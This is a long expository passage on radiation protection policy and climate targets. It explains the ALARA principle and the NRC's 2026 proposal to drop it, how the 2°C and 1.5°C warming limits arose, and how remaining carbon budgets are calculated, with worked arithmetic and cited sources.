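The 2026 proposal would allow employers to let a worker exceed certain yearly limits if they took specified precautions and kept the worker's total dose over several years below a cap. ICRP's five-year average also lets employers shift doses between years, but no single year's dose may exceed 50 mSv.

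## Keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable

An American employer who gives 1,000 workers 49 mSv each in a year stays within the limit. At ICRP's estimate of 4% per sievert, those doses will eventually cause about two fatal cancers. Cheap shielding might cut the doses to 5 mSv and prevent nine-tenths of the harm, but the limit gives the employer no reason to buy it.

Reducing a dose that is already below a harm threshold gains nothing, but under the linear model every reduction prevents some harm. Radiation regulators therefore added a second duty, to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) even below the limit. What counts as reasonable depends largely on what a further reduction would cost.

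### From "practicable" to "optimisation"

In 1959 ICRP recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable", which a cautious reader could take as requiring every available precaution. In 1965 it changed this to "readily achievable" and added that economic and social considerations mattered. It replaced "readily" with "reasonably" in 1973. The United States made the principle a regulatory standard in the mid-1970s, according to E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half-century-old radiation standard*.

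ICRP now calls this process "optimisation". The International Atomic Energy Agency's definition covers the number of people exposed and the likelihood of exposure, as well as the size of each dose.

The newer word also makes it clearer that a plant can have too much protection. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gives an example in McDermott (2026), *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. A worker entering an area with radioactive material in the air might wear full protective equipment and a respirator. The equipment slows the worker down and causes heat stress, which could do more harm than a small dose of radiation.

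### The price of an avoided dose

An assessor can decide what is reasonable by putting a price on avoided dose. The assessor first adds up everyone's doses to get the collective dose, so ten people who receive 2 mSv each have a collective dose of 20 person-mSv. The NRC's guidance, NUREG-1530, values avoided dose at $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars, or $520 per person-mSv.

The NRC calculates this price by multiplying the risk of fatal cancer per rem by the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Elsewhere in its 2026 proposal it uses a cancer risk of 0.0005 per rem. At that risk, the price amounts to

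5,200 ÷ 0.0005 = $10.4 million per death prevented

Suppose a repair job would give 20 workers 3 mSv each, or 60 person-mSv in total. A layer of shielding costs $10,000 and halves the dose. A second layer costs another $12,000 and halves what remains:

first layer: 10,000 ÷ 30 ≈ $333 per person-mSv avoided

second layer: 12,000 ÷ 15 = $800 per person-mSv avoided

The plant should buy only the first layer. It has to judge each layer separately, because the two together cost $489 per person-mSv and would pass the test. It should also subtract any dose workers receive while installing the shielding.

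The calculation assumes the linear model, since shielding prevents no cancers among workers whose doses are below a harm threshold.

The test also doesn't account for who receives the dose. It counts 15 mSv to one worker the same as 0.75 mSv to each of 20, so the cheapest option for a plant might be to give a few specialists most of the exposure. The limit protects those specialists, which is why ICRP wants both a limit and optimisation.

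### Britain's test of gross disproportion

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts interpret the phrase using *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when part of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

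Under the NRC's price, a precaution is not required if it costs more than its benefit is worth. A British employer has to go further, though no court has fixed how far. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has suggested that costs up to three times the benefit can be reasonable for protecting workers. For protecting the public, it has suggested a factor of 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high.

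In the shielding example, the second layer costs $12,000 and prevents exposure worth 15 × 520 = $7,800. The cost is about 1.5 times the benefit, so a British employer would probably have to install the layer.

HSE also uses an upper and a lower bound on the yearly risk of death. Above the upper bound, it considers the risk unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances. Below the lower bound, it considers the risk broadly acceptable and does not usually press for more precautions, although the legal duty continues. Between the bounds, an employer may run the risk only after taking every reasonably practicable precaution. ICRP's 1990 coefficients, 4% per sievert for workers and 5% for the public, turn these bounds into approximate doses:

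| | Yearly risk of death | Equivalent yearly dose |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, workers | 1 in 1,000 | 25 mSv |
| Upper bound, public | 1 in 10,000 | 2 mSv |
| Lower bound, workers | 1 in 1 million | 0.025 mSv |
| Lower bound, public | 1 in 1 million | 0.02 mSv |

Britain's limits of 20 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public fall just inside the upper bounds, while the American limit of 50 mSv for workers is twice the upper bound. The conversion is rough because a cancer caused by this year's dose kills years later. The lower bound matters for the American dispute because, below it, inspectors can stop asking for further dose reductions.

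### What happened to doses

In the United States, the average dose among reactor workers with a measurable dose fell from roughly 6–7 mSv a year in the early 1980s to about 1 mSv by the mid-2010s, according to the NRC's regular exposure reports. The general limit of 50 mSv a year did not fall in that time.

It is hard to say how much of this reduction was due to ALARA. The early figures were unusually high because plants were making extensive changes after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Plants also have reasons to reduce exposure apart from ALARA, since work in areas with more radiation takes longer and costs more. No comparable group of American reactors operated without ALARA.

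Doses to the public were low too. When EPA studied emissions to air from 412 facilities in the 1980s, it found that the most exposed person received no more than 0.01 mSv a year from most facilities, and no more than 0.1 mSv, a tenth of today's public limit, from any of them. The NRC acknowledges that ALARA has generally led to low doses, but argues that plants have often cut doses further than was reasonable.

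### The case for removing it

In his 2025 order, President Trump also told the NRC to reconsider ALARA. Zhang quotes the order's claim that ALARA and the linear model produce "irrational results", such as requiring nuclear plants to protect people from radiation below naturally occurring levels. This comparison is weak evidence of irrationality, because whether an extra millisievert is worth avoiding depends on the cost of avoiding it, not on the natural dose.

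The Energy Department, which sets the rules for its own reactors and some run by contractors, acted before the NRC. Zhang reports that it made a similar change to its regulations in 2025 without a public rulemaking. In January 2026, NPR (2026) published rewritten safety, security and environmental rules that the department had shared with reactor companies but not the public. By July the department had stopped using ALARA, according to McDermott.

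The NRC defended ALARA as recently as 2021, explaining that a company complies by taking reasonable measures and does not have to reach the lowest possible dose. The agency still considers that description correct, but in July 2026 it proposed removing ALARA because practice no longer matches the description.

According to the NRC, plant operators have come to feel that they must use every available means of reducing a dose, however small the reduction, partly because they fear enforcement. Because "reasonable" is subjective, inspectors can apply it inconsistently, and nobody knows when a plant has done enough. In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, the agency's chairman, Nieh, objects to an "open-ended expectation" of ever lower exposure.

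As evidence, the NRC points out that companies vary widely in how much they will spend to avoid a dose, and generally spend well above the NRC's own figure of $5,200 per person-rem. This fits its argument, but a plant can have good commercial reasons to spend more. For example, a skilled welder who reaches the yearly dose limit can't do any more radiation work that year, and restricted areas need additional surveys.

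The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also argues in *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (2026) that keeping ALARA can add costs "without a measurable safety benefit". That argument is weak at these doses because even very large studies can't confirm or rule out a benefit.

### The graded approach

In place of ALARA, the NRC proposes a "graded approach to dose management", in which a company has to take more precautions as expected doses rise towards the limit. It gives these examples:

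| Expected yearly dose | What follows |
|---|---|
| Worker, above 1 mSv | The employer must train the worker in radiation safety |
| Worker, above 5 mSv | The employer must monitor that worker's dose |
| Worker, above 50 mSv | The employer must use a special procedure for exceeding the limit |
| Member of the public, below 0.25 mSv | The company need not analyse further reductions |
| Member of the public, 0.25 mSv or more, up to the limit of 1 mSv | The company compares the cost of further reductions with their benefit |

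The first two worker levels are existing triggers. The public levels would appear in guidance as one acceptable way to comply, and companies could propose other ways. Under the planned guidance for workers, an employer could reject a precaution that costs more than $5,200 per person-rem avoided.

Much of ALARA would therefore survive as a cost-benefit test with a definite stopping point, but its purpose would change. The proposed definition requires precautions to keep anyone from exceeding the limit, and the NRC writes that reducing public doses below the limit is "not necessary" in itself. This fits poorly with the linear model, which the NRC has decided to keep. If risk is proportional to dose, cutting a dose from 40 mSv to 20 prevents as much cancer as cutting it from 60 to 40, even though only the second cut brings the dose within the limit.

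### Objections

The critics agree with the NRC about what ALARA means. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told McDermott that ALARA became a political target because people wrongly believe it requires the lowest possible dose at any cost. He wants the NRC to improve the principle. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, agreed that greater clarity would help, but had expected the agency to define "reasonable" and keep ALARA.

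The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, argues in *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) that new guidance with explicit stopping points could solve the problem. The NRC replies that a clarification would not provide a lasting solution. But the NRC already puts a dollar value on avoided dose, and it used $1,000 per person-rem in its 1975 rules on reactor emissions. Writing the current value into ALARA as a stopping point would address most of the agency's complaint without removing the duty to reduce doses.

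The expected savings are also small. In its draft analysis, the NRC estimates that industry would save about $9.5 million a year, which Environmental Protection Network calculates is about $560 for each of more than 17,000 licences. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that ALARA has imposed great economic costs. Nieh expects little change at existing plants but thinks clearer requirements could speed up the design and construction of new reactors. The former EPA staff reply that the NRC has not identified any reactor that ALARA delayed.

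The same draft analysis lists increased exposure of workers and the public under "benefits", and describes the health effects as of "unknown magnitude" but probably minimal. The NRC could estimate them for any assumed increase in dose, since it has both a risk coefficient and a price. Including savings to regulators, the proposal would save about $10.5 million a year. The increase in collective dose that would cancel this out is

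10,500,000 ÷ 5,200 ≈ 2,000 person-rem a year

which is the same as an extra 0.2 mSv a year for each of 100,000 people. By the NRC's coefficient, it would cause about one additional fatal cancer for each year of exposure. Because the price is in 2014 dollars, a somewhat smaller increase would now be enough.

It is unclear whether doses would rise that much. The NRC expects them to stay far below the limits, and Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told McDermott that companies would not "let everything run up to the limits". Existing plants could keep their present programmes, and working in high-radiation areas would still cost extra. The Union of Concerned Scientists fears that companies will spend less on shielding and other protection. This seems more likely at new facilities, which have yet to pay for their shielding, than at plants that already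 have it.

Some parts of the proposal would loosen controls more directly. The NRC wants to raise its standard for radioactive emissions from 0.1 mSv a year to 0.25 mSv. It estimates that 70 years of exposure at the new level would carry a fatal cancer risk of 8.7 in 10,000, compared with 3.5 in 10,000 at the current one.

The NRC considers this risk small compared with the 20% of Americans who will die of cancer anyway. It adds that the calculation assumes an unusually exposed person and that real doses would be much lower. Environmental Protection Network answers that the ordinary cancer rate is irrelevant to how much risk a company may impose on its neighbours. It points out that EPA was aiming for a risk of about 1 in 10,000 when it considered 0.25 mSv in 1989 and rejected it as too high.

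The former EPA staff also criticise the NRC for dropping the limit of 0.02 mSv in any one hour in unrestricted areas. An inspector can check compliance with an instrument, so removing the limit seems inconsistent with the agency's preference for objective requirements.

The strongest objection to dropping ALARA is that a 50 mSv limit is easier to defend when few workers approach it than when it is the main protection against cancer. The NRC had declined to adopt the ICRP's 20 mSv limit partly because workers already received less than that, and ALARA was one of the reasons their doses were so low. Higley told McDermott that if the United States drops ALARA, it may need to adopt the international limit.

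The NRC published the proposal on 15 July 2026 and took comments until 31 August, according to National Law Review. It expected to finish the rule within months, but no final radiation rule had appeared by early December. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* reports that the NRC did publish a final rule on licensing disputes under the same executive order on 3 November. The NRC's licensees must still comply with ALARA until a final radiation rule takes effect.

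## How the 2°C and 1.5°C targets were chosen

Radiation limits apply to individuals, and researchers can compare people who received different doses. Everyone shares the same climate, so there is no unexposed group. The first people to suggest a limit on global warming instead compared the present with the Earth's past.

### Nordhaus and the range of past temperatures

In *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (1975), the economist William Nordhaus set out to calculate the cheapest way to keep carbon dioxide in the air below a limit. He knew of no proposed limit, so he had to choose one himself.

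He thought it reasonable to keep the climate well within its normal long-term range. Global temperature had varied by about 5°C between types of climate, and the 1970s were already near the warm end. Another 2 or 3°C of warming would make the world hotter than at any time in the last several hundred thousand years.

People often cite this passage as the origin of the 2°C target, though Nordhaus measured warming from the temperature of his own day, not from pre-industrial levels as in the modern target. He used a doubling of carbon dioxide as his limit, which studies then expected to cause 0.6 to 2.4°C of warming. Later best estimates of 2.5 to 3°C would bring a doubling close to the edge of his range.

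Nordhaus called his way of setting limits "deeply unsatisfactory" and the limits rough guesses. He also tried a stricter and a looser limit, but the choice made little difference at the time because none of the three required any cut in emissions in his model before the period centred on 2020. He also expected mistakes to be correctable, since the oceans would absorb carbon dioxide once people stopped burning fossil fuels. This was too optimistic, because most of the warming would last for many centuries after emissions stopped, as Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues point out in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2015).

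Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014), a history of the target, notes that the temperature limit was a side issue both in this paper and in another that Nordhaus published in 1977.

### The Stockholm report

By 1990 an international advisory group on greenhouse gases was looking for a limit that governments could use. Its report for the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), *Targets and indicators of climatic change* (Rijsberman and Swart, 1990), considered limits on temperature, sea-level rise and carbon dioxide.

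According to the report, warming beyond 1°C might set off rapid and unpredictable responses that could do extensive damage to ecosystems. The report treated 2°C as an upper limit, beyond which the risk of grave damage was expected to grow quickly. Only the 2°C figure became famous, although the report gives no reason to think that warming between 1 and 2°C is safe.

Participants at a three-day workshop in Rotterdam agreed on these targets. SEI recommended responding to the remaining uncertainty by reviewing the targets periodically rather than waiting.

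SEI now describes its report as the key source of the 2°C target, but Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011), in *2°C*, conclude that the target has no clear origin. The same advisory group had already discussed 2°C at a conference in Bellagio, Italy, in 1987, and during the 1990s several groups reached the number for different reasons. Climate modellers routinely calculated the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and 2°C lay within their usual range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. Cointe and colleagues suggest that this made the number familiar.

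### WBGU's tolerable window

The 1992 UN climate convention commits countries to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but does not specify how much warming is dangerous. The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), which advises the German government, proposed an answer for the convention's first conference, in Berlin in 1995.

Earlier studies usually started from emissions and calculated the resulting warming. In *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), WBGU instead first decided how much climate change nature and society could tolerate, then calculated which emissions would keep climate change within that limit.

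For nature, WBGU used the range of global temperatures since the last warm period between ice ages, about 125,000 years ago. Present ecosystems had developed within this range, and WBGU expected them to change drastically outside it. It put the warmest average at 16.1°C and added half a degree:

highest tolerable temperature: 16.1 + 0.5 = 16.6°C

warming still allowed in 1995: 16.6 − 15.3 = 1.3°C

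The world had already warmed by about 0.7°C since pre-industrial times, so the limit amounted to 2.0°C in total.

The half degree makes the limit looser, unlike a safety factor in toxicology, which makes it stricter. WBGU wanted generous bounds so that it would not overstate the necessary emission cuts, and it described its results as a minimum. Without the half degree, the same calculation gives 1.5°C.

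WBGU also set a lower bound by subtracting half a degree from the coldest average of the last ice age, 10.4°C, to get 9.9°C. The tolerable range therefore includes the temperatures of an ice age, when ice sheets covered much of northern Europe and North America. A temperature the Earth has experienced before isn't necessarily one that billions of people can live with. Knutti and colleagues similarly note that past climates are a better guide for natural systems than for human ones. People now have better technology for reducing risks, but there are also far more people to support.

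### A speed limit as well

In addition to a temperature limit, WBGU set a limit on how fast the world could warm, because ecosystems and societies need time to adapt.

WBGU assumed that society could bear climate costs of at most 5% of world economic output a year. Economists thought that costs of 3 to 5% over many decades would seriously disrupt society. For comparison, West Germany was then transferring about 5% of national output to the East each year. Most estimates put the cost of warming by 0.2°C a decade at 1 to 2%, but they left out droughts, floods and storms. WBGU judged that including these could raise the cost to 5%, so it set the maximum rate at 0.2°C a decade.

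It then assumed that costs rise with the square of the rate of warming, and that adapting gets harder over the last degree before the limit. In that last degree:

cost = 5% × (rate ÷ 0.2)² ÷ degrees left

Setting the cost equal to 5% gives the highest rate allowed:

rate = 0.2 × √(degrees left)

WBGU's limits allow the world to warm by only 0.1°C a decade when it is a quarter of a degree below the maximum temperature, and not at all once it reaches the maximum. WBGU called its assumptions about costs an educated guess. It also argued for the same top rate, 0.2°C a decade, on the grounds that ecosystems probably struggle to adapt to more than 0.1°C a decade, a figure it doubled to be generous.

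The limit on the rate of warming never became as well known as the temperature limit. Knutti and colleagues think long-term rates have perhaps received too little attention, though natural variation makes short-term rates a poor target.

### Updating the calculation

Roger Pielke Jr., in *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, traces the Paris target directly to WBGU and objects that nobody updated it when the evidence changed. WBGU had taken its past temperatures from a little-known 1987 analysis. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, estimated that the last warm period was 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. Pielke takes the lower figure and adds WBGU's half degree:

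0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0°C above pre-industrial

He concludes that the target should be 1°C rather than 2°C. But the upper figure still gives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0°C, so the updated method supports any target from 1 to 2°C. His criticism is still useful because it shows that the original calculation could not have set the limit to within half a degree.

Pielke also quotes a 1999 paper by the method's developers, who described all their numerical results as provisional. WBGU soon stopped relying on past temperatures alone. WBGU (2003) kept the 2°C limit after reviewing the effects of warming on ecosystems, food, water, health and the economy.

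### From a proposal to a UN goal

In 1996 the environment ministers of the European Union declared that global temperature should not rise more than 2°C above its pre-industrial level. They added that carbon dioxide should therefore stay below 550 parts per million, about twice its pre-industrial level. This limit was too high for the 2°C target. In 2001 the IPCC equated 2°C with roughly 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide, because other greenhouse gases add to the warming.

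The IPCC was careful to attribute the 2°C limit to the EU and did not endorse it. Still, researchers began to study what 2°C would involve because politicians had mentioned it, and politicians could then cite the research. Cointe and colleagues argue that the number gained authority from this exchange, although neither side clearly took responsibility for it.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrialised countries but no temperature goal. The EU returned to the 2°C target in 2005 and urged other countries to adopt it. The United States resisted, and Carbon Brief reports that US diplomats removed references to 2°C from a draft statement for the 2008 summit of the G8, a group of large industrial countries.

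At Copenhagen in 2009, negotiators failed to agree on a binding treaty. Some leaders instead produced a short accord that recognised "the scientific view that the increase in global temperature should be below 2°C". Knutti and colleagues say that no scientific assessment had ever recommended a particular target. The IPCC's mandate doesn't allow it to recommend one. At Cancún in 2010, governments formally adopted the goal of holding warming below 2°C.

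### How 1.5°C entered

The Alliance of Small Island States had opposed 2°C from the start of these talks. In 2007 it was the only other group to discuss the EU's 2°C target, and it called the target insufficient. Several of its members are atoll nations, where most land lies within a few metres of sea level. Their slogan at Copenhagen was "1.5 to stay alive".

Local warming can also differ greatly from the global average. Knutti and colleagues report that when the world has warmed by 2°C on average, some land areas will have warmed by up to 5°C. They ask whether using an average is acceptable if it leaves half the world living dangerously.

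At Cancún, governments did not adopt the 1.5°C target the islands wanted, but they agreed to review whether 2°C was adequate and to consider strengthening it to 1.5°C. Between 2013 and 2015, negotiators questioned scientists in a series of meetings called the Structured Expert Dialogue.

Its final report called 2°C a "defence line", an upper limit that governments should defend stringently while aiming for less warming. It rejected the idea of 2°C as a guardrail separating safe warming from dangerous warming. The report conceded that the evidence on 1.5°C was less robust, but recommended pushing the defence line as low as possible. By then more than 100 countries supported 1.5°C.

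In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, countries set a goal of holding warming "well below" 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. This wording included the 1.5°C limit that small island states wanted without requiring other countries to promise to meet it.

The Paris conference also asked the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, so much of the research comparing 1.5°C with 2°C came after governments had written both into the agreement. Toxicologists similarly chose the safety factor of 100 before they divided it into two factors of ten.

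### What half a degree changes

The IPCC's 2018 special report projected that 70 to 90% of the remaining warm-water coral reefs would disappear at 1.5°C, and more than 99% at 2°C. The Arctic Ocean would lose its summer sea ice about once a century at 1.5°C but at least once a decade at 2°C. Sea level in 2100 would be about 10 centimetres lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C, and up to 10 million fewer people would face the risks of sea level rise.

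These differences are a good reason to prefer 1.5°C. They don't make it a harm threshold, and for coral reefs it clearly isn't one.

Some harms also rise steeply without any threshold. Knutti and colleagues report that very hot days become about six times as common in a world 1°C warmer, and more than 20 times as common in a world 2°C warmer. A bell curve shows why. Suppose that a day counts as very hot if only one day in 1,000 used to reach that temperature, and that each degree of global warming moves the whole curve by half a standard deviation:

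no warming: 1.0 day in 1,000

1°C of warming: 4.8 days in 1,000

2°C of warming: 18 days in 1,000

The second degree adds more than three times as many hot days as the first, although each degree shifts the curve by the same amount. A graph of these numbers would bend upwards, with no sharp change at 1.5 or 2°C where a regulator could set a limit.

Sudden jumps are possible too. The IPCC judged in 2018 that warming of around 1.5 to 2°C could trigger the irreversible loss of the Greenland ice sheet or an instability in Antarctica, which would raise sea levels by several metres over centuries or longer. This is perhaps the strongest scientific argument for a limit in that range, but the range includes both targets, so the argument doesn't show that 2°C is safe. Knutti and colleagues found little evidence of a single threshold for the whole planet, an idea explored in research on planetary boundaries.

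### The case against the targets

Knutti and colleagues describe 2°C as a political compromise between what governments found tolerable and what they thought they could achieve. Scientists can estimate the consequences of each level of warming, but deciding which consequences are acceptable also involves ethics and fairness. ICRP had the same difficulty when it chose 20 mSv a year and called its approach subjective. The Copenhagen Accord instead attributed the choice to science, which made the target look more certain than it was.

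In a 2014 article in *Nature*, David Victor and Charles Kennel urged governments to abandon the 2°C goal. They thought it was practically unachievable and let politicians pretend to be acting. They also objected to using surface temperature as the measure, because it had risen slowly since the late 1990s while the oceans kept absorbing heat. They wanted governments to track several of the planet's "vital signs" instead, such as ocean heat and the concentration of carbon dioxide.

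Their objection to surface temperature has weakened, because the surface soon began to warm quickly again. Knutti and colleagues also defend temperature as the best single measure. It has a record of more than a century, it tracks many kinds of damage, and it rises roughly in line with the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Records of ocean heat are shorter, and ocean heat is a poor guide to conditions on land.

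The charge that the target lets politicians pretend to act is harder to answer, because nobody can blame any one country for missing it. Cointe and colleagues note that negotiators considered several kinds of long-term goal and could agree only on 2°C, which was the easiest to understand but also the vaguest and least binding. The target may have succeeded partly because it required so little of each country.

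### The case for a shared round number

Richard Betts of the UK's Met Office compares the 2°C target to a speed limit. The danger of a given speed depends on the car, the driver and the weather, but a separate limit for every journey would be unworkable, so authorities use judgement and experience to choose a simple number. Few people would call a limit of 50 kilometres an hour unscientific just because 48 might work as well.

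A shared number also helps governments coordinate. It lets negotiators add up national pledges and see how far they fall short, and without it each round of talks could reopen the question of how much warming to accept. A briefing published by AirClim, an environmental group, argues that the 2°C limit had already influenced national targets in the EU, Japan, Mexico, South Africa and elsewhere, and that some countries had put long-term goals into law.

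This is reasonable evidence that the target influenced what governments promised, but weaker evidence that it changed what they did, since countries that wanted to cut emissions might have done so anyway. Knutti and colleagues judged in 2015 that the target had been useful for discussion but had not led to the necessary cuts.

The comparison with speed limits also has two weaknesses. Nobody can fine a country for the world's temperature the way police fine a driver for speeding. And authorities can lower a speed limit after too many accidents, but Knutti and colleagues stress that the climate doesn't allow this kind of trial and error. Both weaknesses concern what governments do with the number, and neither shows that another number would have worked better.

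### Overshoot

The World Meteorological Organization estimated that 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the late nineteenth century, which made it the first calendar year above 1.5°C. Its estimate for 2025 was about 1.44°C. Scientists generally interpret the Paris goal as an average over about 20 years, because natural variation can make any one year unusually warm or cool. A single year above 1.5°C therefore doesn't mean the world has missed the goal.

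To remove this variation, Piers Forster and colleagues estimate the warming that people have caused. In 2025 they put it at 1.36°C for the previous year, rising by about 0.27°C a decade. At that pace it would reach 1.5°C in

(1.5 − 1.36) ÷ 0.27 ≈ 0.5 decades

or around 2030. The world has also exceeded WBGU's forgotten speed limit. With 0.64°C left before 2°C, WBGU's formula allows 0.2 × √0.64 = 0.16°C a decade, and the actual rate is well above that.

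The UN Environment Programme concluded in November 2025 that the world would very probably pass 1.5°C of warming within a decade. It estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C this century, and that warming would still reach 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries fully met their pledges.

Supporters of the 1.5°C target now mostly hope for an overshoot, in which the temperature passes 1.5°C and later returns to it. The Paris Agreement doesn't specify whether this would count as meeting the goal. Returning would require removing carbon dioxide from the air, about five years' worth of today's emissions for every 0.1°C of cooling. Some damage would still remain, because extinct species don't come back and a lost Greenland ice sheet might regrow only in a climate colder than today's.

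ICRP's limit for radiation workers also allows a kind of overshoot, because it is a five-year average with a higher cap on any single year. One could read the two Paris numbers the same way, with 1.5°C as the level to return to and "well below" 2°C as the cap in the meantime. But an employer can move a worker to other duties, while nobody yet knows how to remove, at an acceptable cost, enough carbon dioxide to reverse an overshoot.

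### The International Court of Justice

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave its opinion on what international law requires countries to do about climate change. The UN General Assembly had requested the opinion after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state.

The court concluded that 1.5°C had become the primary temperature goal under the Paris Agreement. The agreement's text gives 2°C at least equal prominence, but the court relied on later decisions in which the parties resolved to pursue 1.5°C, such as those at Glasgow in 2021 and Dubai in 2023. It treated 1.5°C as a goal that countries had agreed on in light of the science, and it did not have to find that harm begins at that temperature.

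The court also held that each country's pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition, and that together the pledges must be capable of achieving the 1.5°C goal. A country that fails to take proper care to prevent serious harm to the climate breaks international law and may owe compensation. Part of this duty comes from customary law, which also binds countries outside the Paris Agreement, such as the United States, which left in January 2026.

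The opinion is advisory and not directly binding, but national courts can rely on it. Under the opinion, countries have to make a serious effort, but they don't automatically break the law if warming exceeds 1.5°C. Still, a government that once treated 1.5°C as an aspiration may now have to defend its policies in court as consistent with that target.

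## Turning temperature targets into carbon budgets

To act on a target of 1.5 or 2°C, governments need to know how much carbon dioxide the world can still emit before warming reaches that level. Climate scientists call this amount the remaining carbon budget, and they calculate it from a relationship that several research groups reported in 2009.

### Warming follows total emissions

Earlier climate limits were usually concentrations, such as the EU's 550 parts per million, or emission levels for a particular year. In April 2009 Myles Allen and colleagues reported in *Nature* that peak warming depended on the total amount of carbon dioxide people ever emitted, and that the timing made little difference. They estimated that emitting a trillion tonnes of carbon would most likely cause peak warming of 2°C, and that people had already emitted about half of that.

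In the same issue, Malte Meinshausen and colleagues included other greenhouse gases and estimated the probability of exceeding 2°C. They put it at 25% if the world emitted 1,000 gigatonnes (Gt, or billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2050, and at 50% if it emitted 1,440 Gt.

Two months later Damon Matthews and colleagues showed that warming is roughly proportional to total emissions, at 1.0 to 2.1°C per trillion tonnes of carbon. In 2021 the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report gave a similar range of 1.0 to 2.3°C, with a best estimate of 1.65°C. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the best estimate equals 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt of carbon dioxide.

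The proportionality comes from two effects that nearly cancel. Warming depends on the percentage increase in carbon dioxide in the air, so going from 400 to 500 parts per million adds about a fifth less warming than going from 300 to 400. But as emissions accumulate, oceans and plants absorb a smaller share of each new tonne, so more of it stays in the air.

Something similar happens after emissions stop. The oceans keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which would cool the surface, but they also absorb less heat, which would warm it, so in most models the temperature stays roughly level.

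Under this relationship, as in the linear no-threshold model for radiation, each additional unit has the same effect regardless of how many came before. Holding the temperature at any level therefore requires net carbon dioxide emissions to fall to about zero. The evidence for this relationship is better than for the radiation model, because climate models agree reasonably well with the warming observed so far. But it connects emissions to temperature, not to harm, so a carbon budget is only as well founded as its temperature target. Nobody has found a comparable constant that connects training compute to danger.

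### The calculation

Joeri Rogelj and colleagues set out the formula in 2019, and the IPCC adopted it for the Sixth Assessment Report:

remaining budget = (temperature limit − warming so far − future warming from other pollutants − warming still to come after emissions stop) ÷ warming per tonne − unmodelled feedbacks

For a limit of 1.5°C, the IPCC started from average warming of 1.07°C in the decade 2010–2019. It expected other pollutants to add about 0.1°C, and its best estimate of the warming still to come after emissions stop was zero:

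(1.5 − 1.07 − 0.1 − 0) ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 730 Gt

This figure counts from the middle of the decade, and the world emitted about 210 Gt between then and the end of 2019. Feedbacks that most models leave out, such as carbon escaping from thawing permafrost, take away about another 10 Gt:

730 − 210 − 10 = 510 Gt

The IPCC estimated that a carbon budget of 500 Gt of CO2, counted from the start of 2020, would give a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The chance is 50% because the true warming per tonne is about as likely to be above the best estimate as below it.

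A better chance requires a larger divisor. The IPCC's likely range for warming per 1,000 Gt was 0.27 to 0.63°C. If the possible values follow a bell curve, there is a 67% chance that the true one is no higher than about 0.53:

(1.5 − 1.07 − 0.1) ÷ 0.53 × 1,000 − 220 ≈ 400 Gt

This matches the IPCC's published budget for a 67% chance. Raising the chance from 50% to 67% removed 100 Gt from the budget, or about two and a half years of emissions. For 2°C, the same change lowered the budget from 1,350 to 1,150 Gt.

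### What remains

Two groups update these budgets every year. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, use the IPCC's method with newer data. The other estimate comes from the Global Carbon Project, an international network of researchers who track emissions. It put the 1.5°C budget at 150 Gt in November, in Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, and the 2°C budget at 1,035 Gt, according to Portfolio's *Megtorpanó kibocsátás, gyorsuló melegedés* (2026), a Hungarian news article. All the figures below are for a 50% chance:

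| | Counted from | Budget for 1.5°C | Years at current emissions | Budget for 2°C | Years at current emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forster and colleagues | start of 2026 | 130 Gt | 3 | 1,050 Gt | 25 |
| Global Carbon Project | start of 2027 | 150 Gt | 3.5 | 1,035 Gt | 24 |

Strangely, the 1.5°C budget that starts a year later is the larger one. In earlier editions, the Global Carbon Project averaged the IPCC's budget and the one from Forster's group, after subtracting the emissions since each starting date. The same procedure reproduces the new figure:

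IPCC: 500 − 250 (2020 to 2025) − 43 (2026) = 207 Gt

Forster and colleagues: 130 − 43 = 87 Gt

average: 147 Gt, or about 150

The two groups' estimates are therefore not independent, and half of the Global Carbon Project's figure apparently still depends on the IPCC's 2021 inputs.

The "years left" figures are calculated as if emissions stay constant and then stop overnight. If emissions fell in a straight line to zero, the same budget would last twice as long. With a straight-line decline from 43.3 Gt a year, the world would have to reach zero in about 7 years to stay within the 1.5°C budget and about 48 years to stay within the 2°C budget.

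### Which probability?

The Paris Agreement doesn't specify how certain governments should be of meeting its temperature goal. The choice has a large effect on the budget, as these estimates by Forster's group for the start of 2026 show:

| Chance of staying below the limit | 1.5°C | 1.8°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 130 Gt | 680 Gt | 1,050 Gt |
| 67% | 80 Gt | 550 Gt | 860 Gt |
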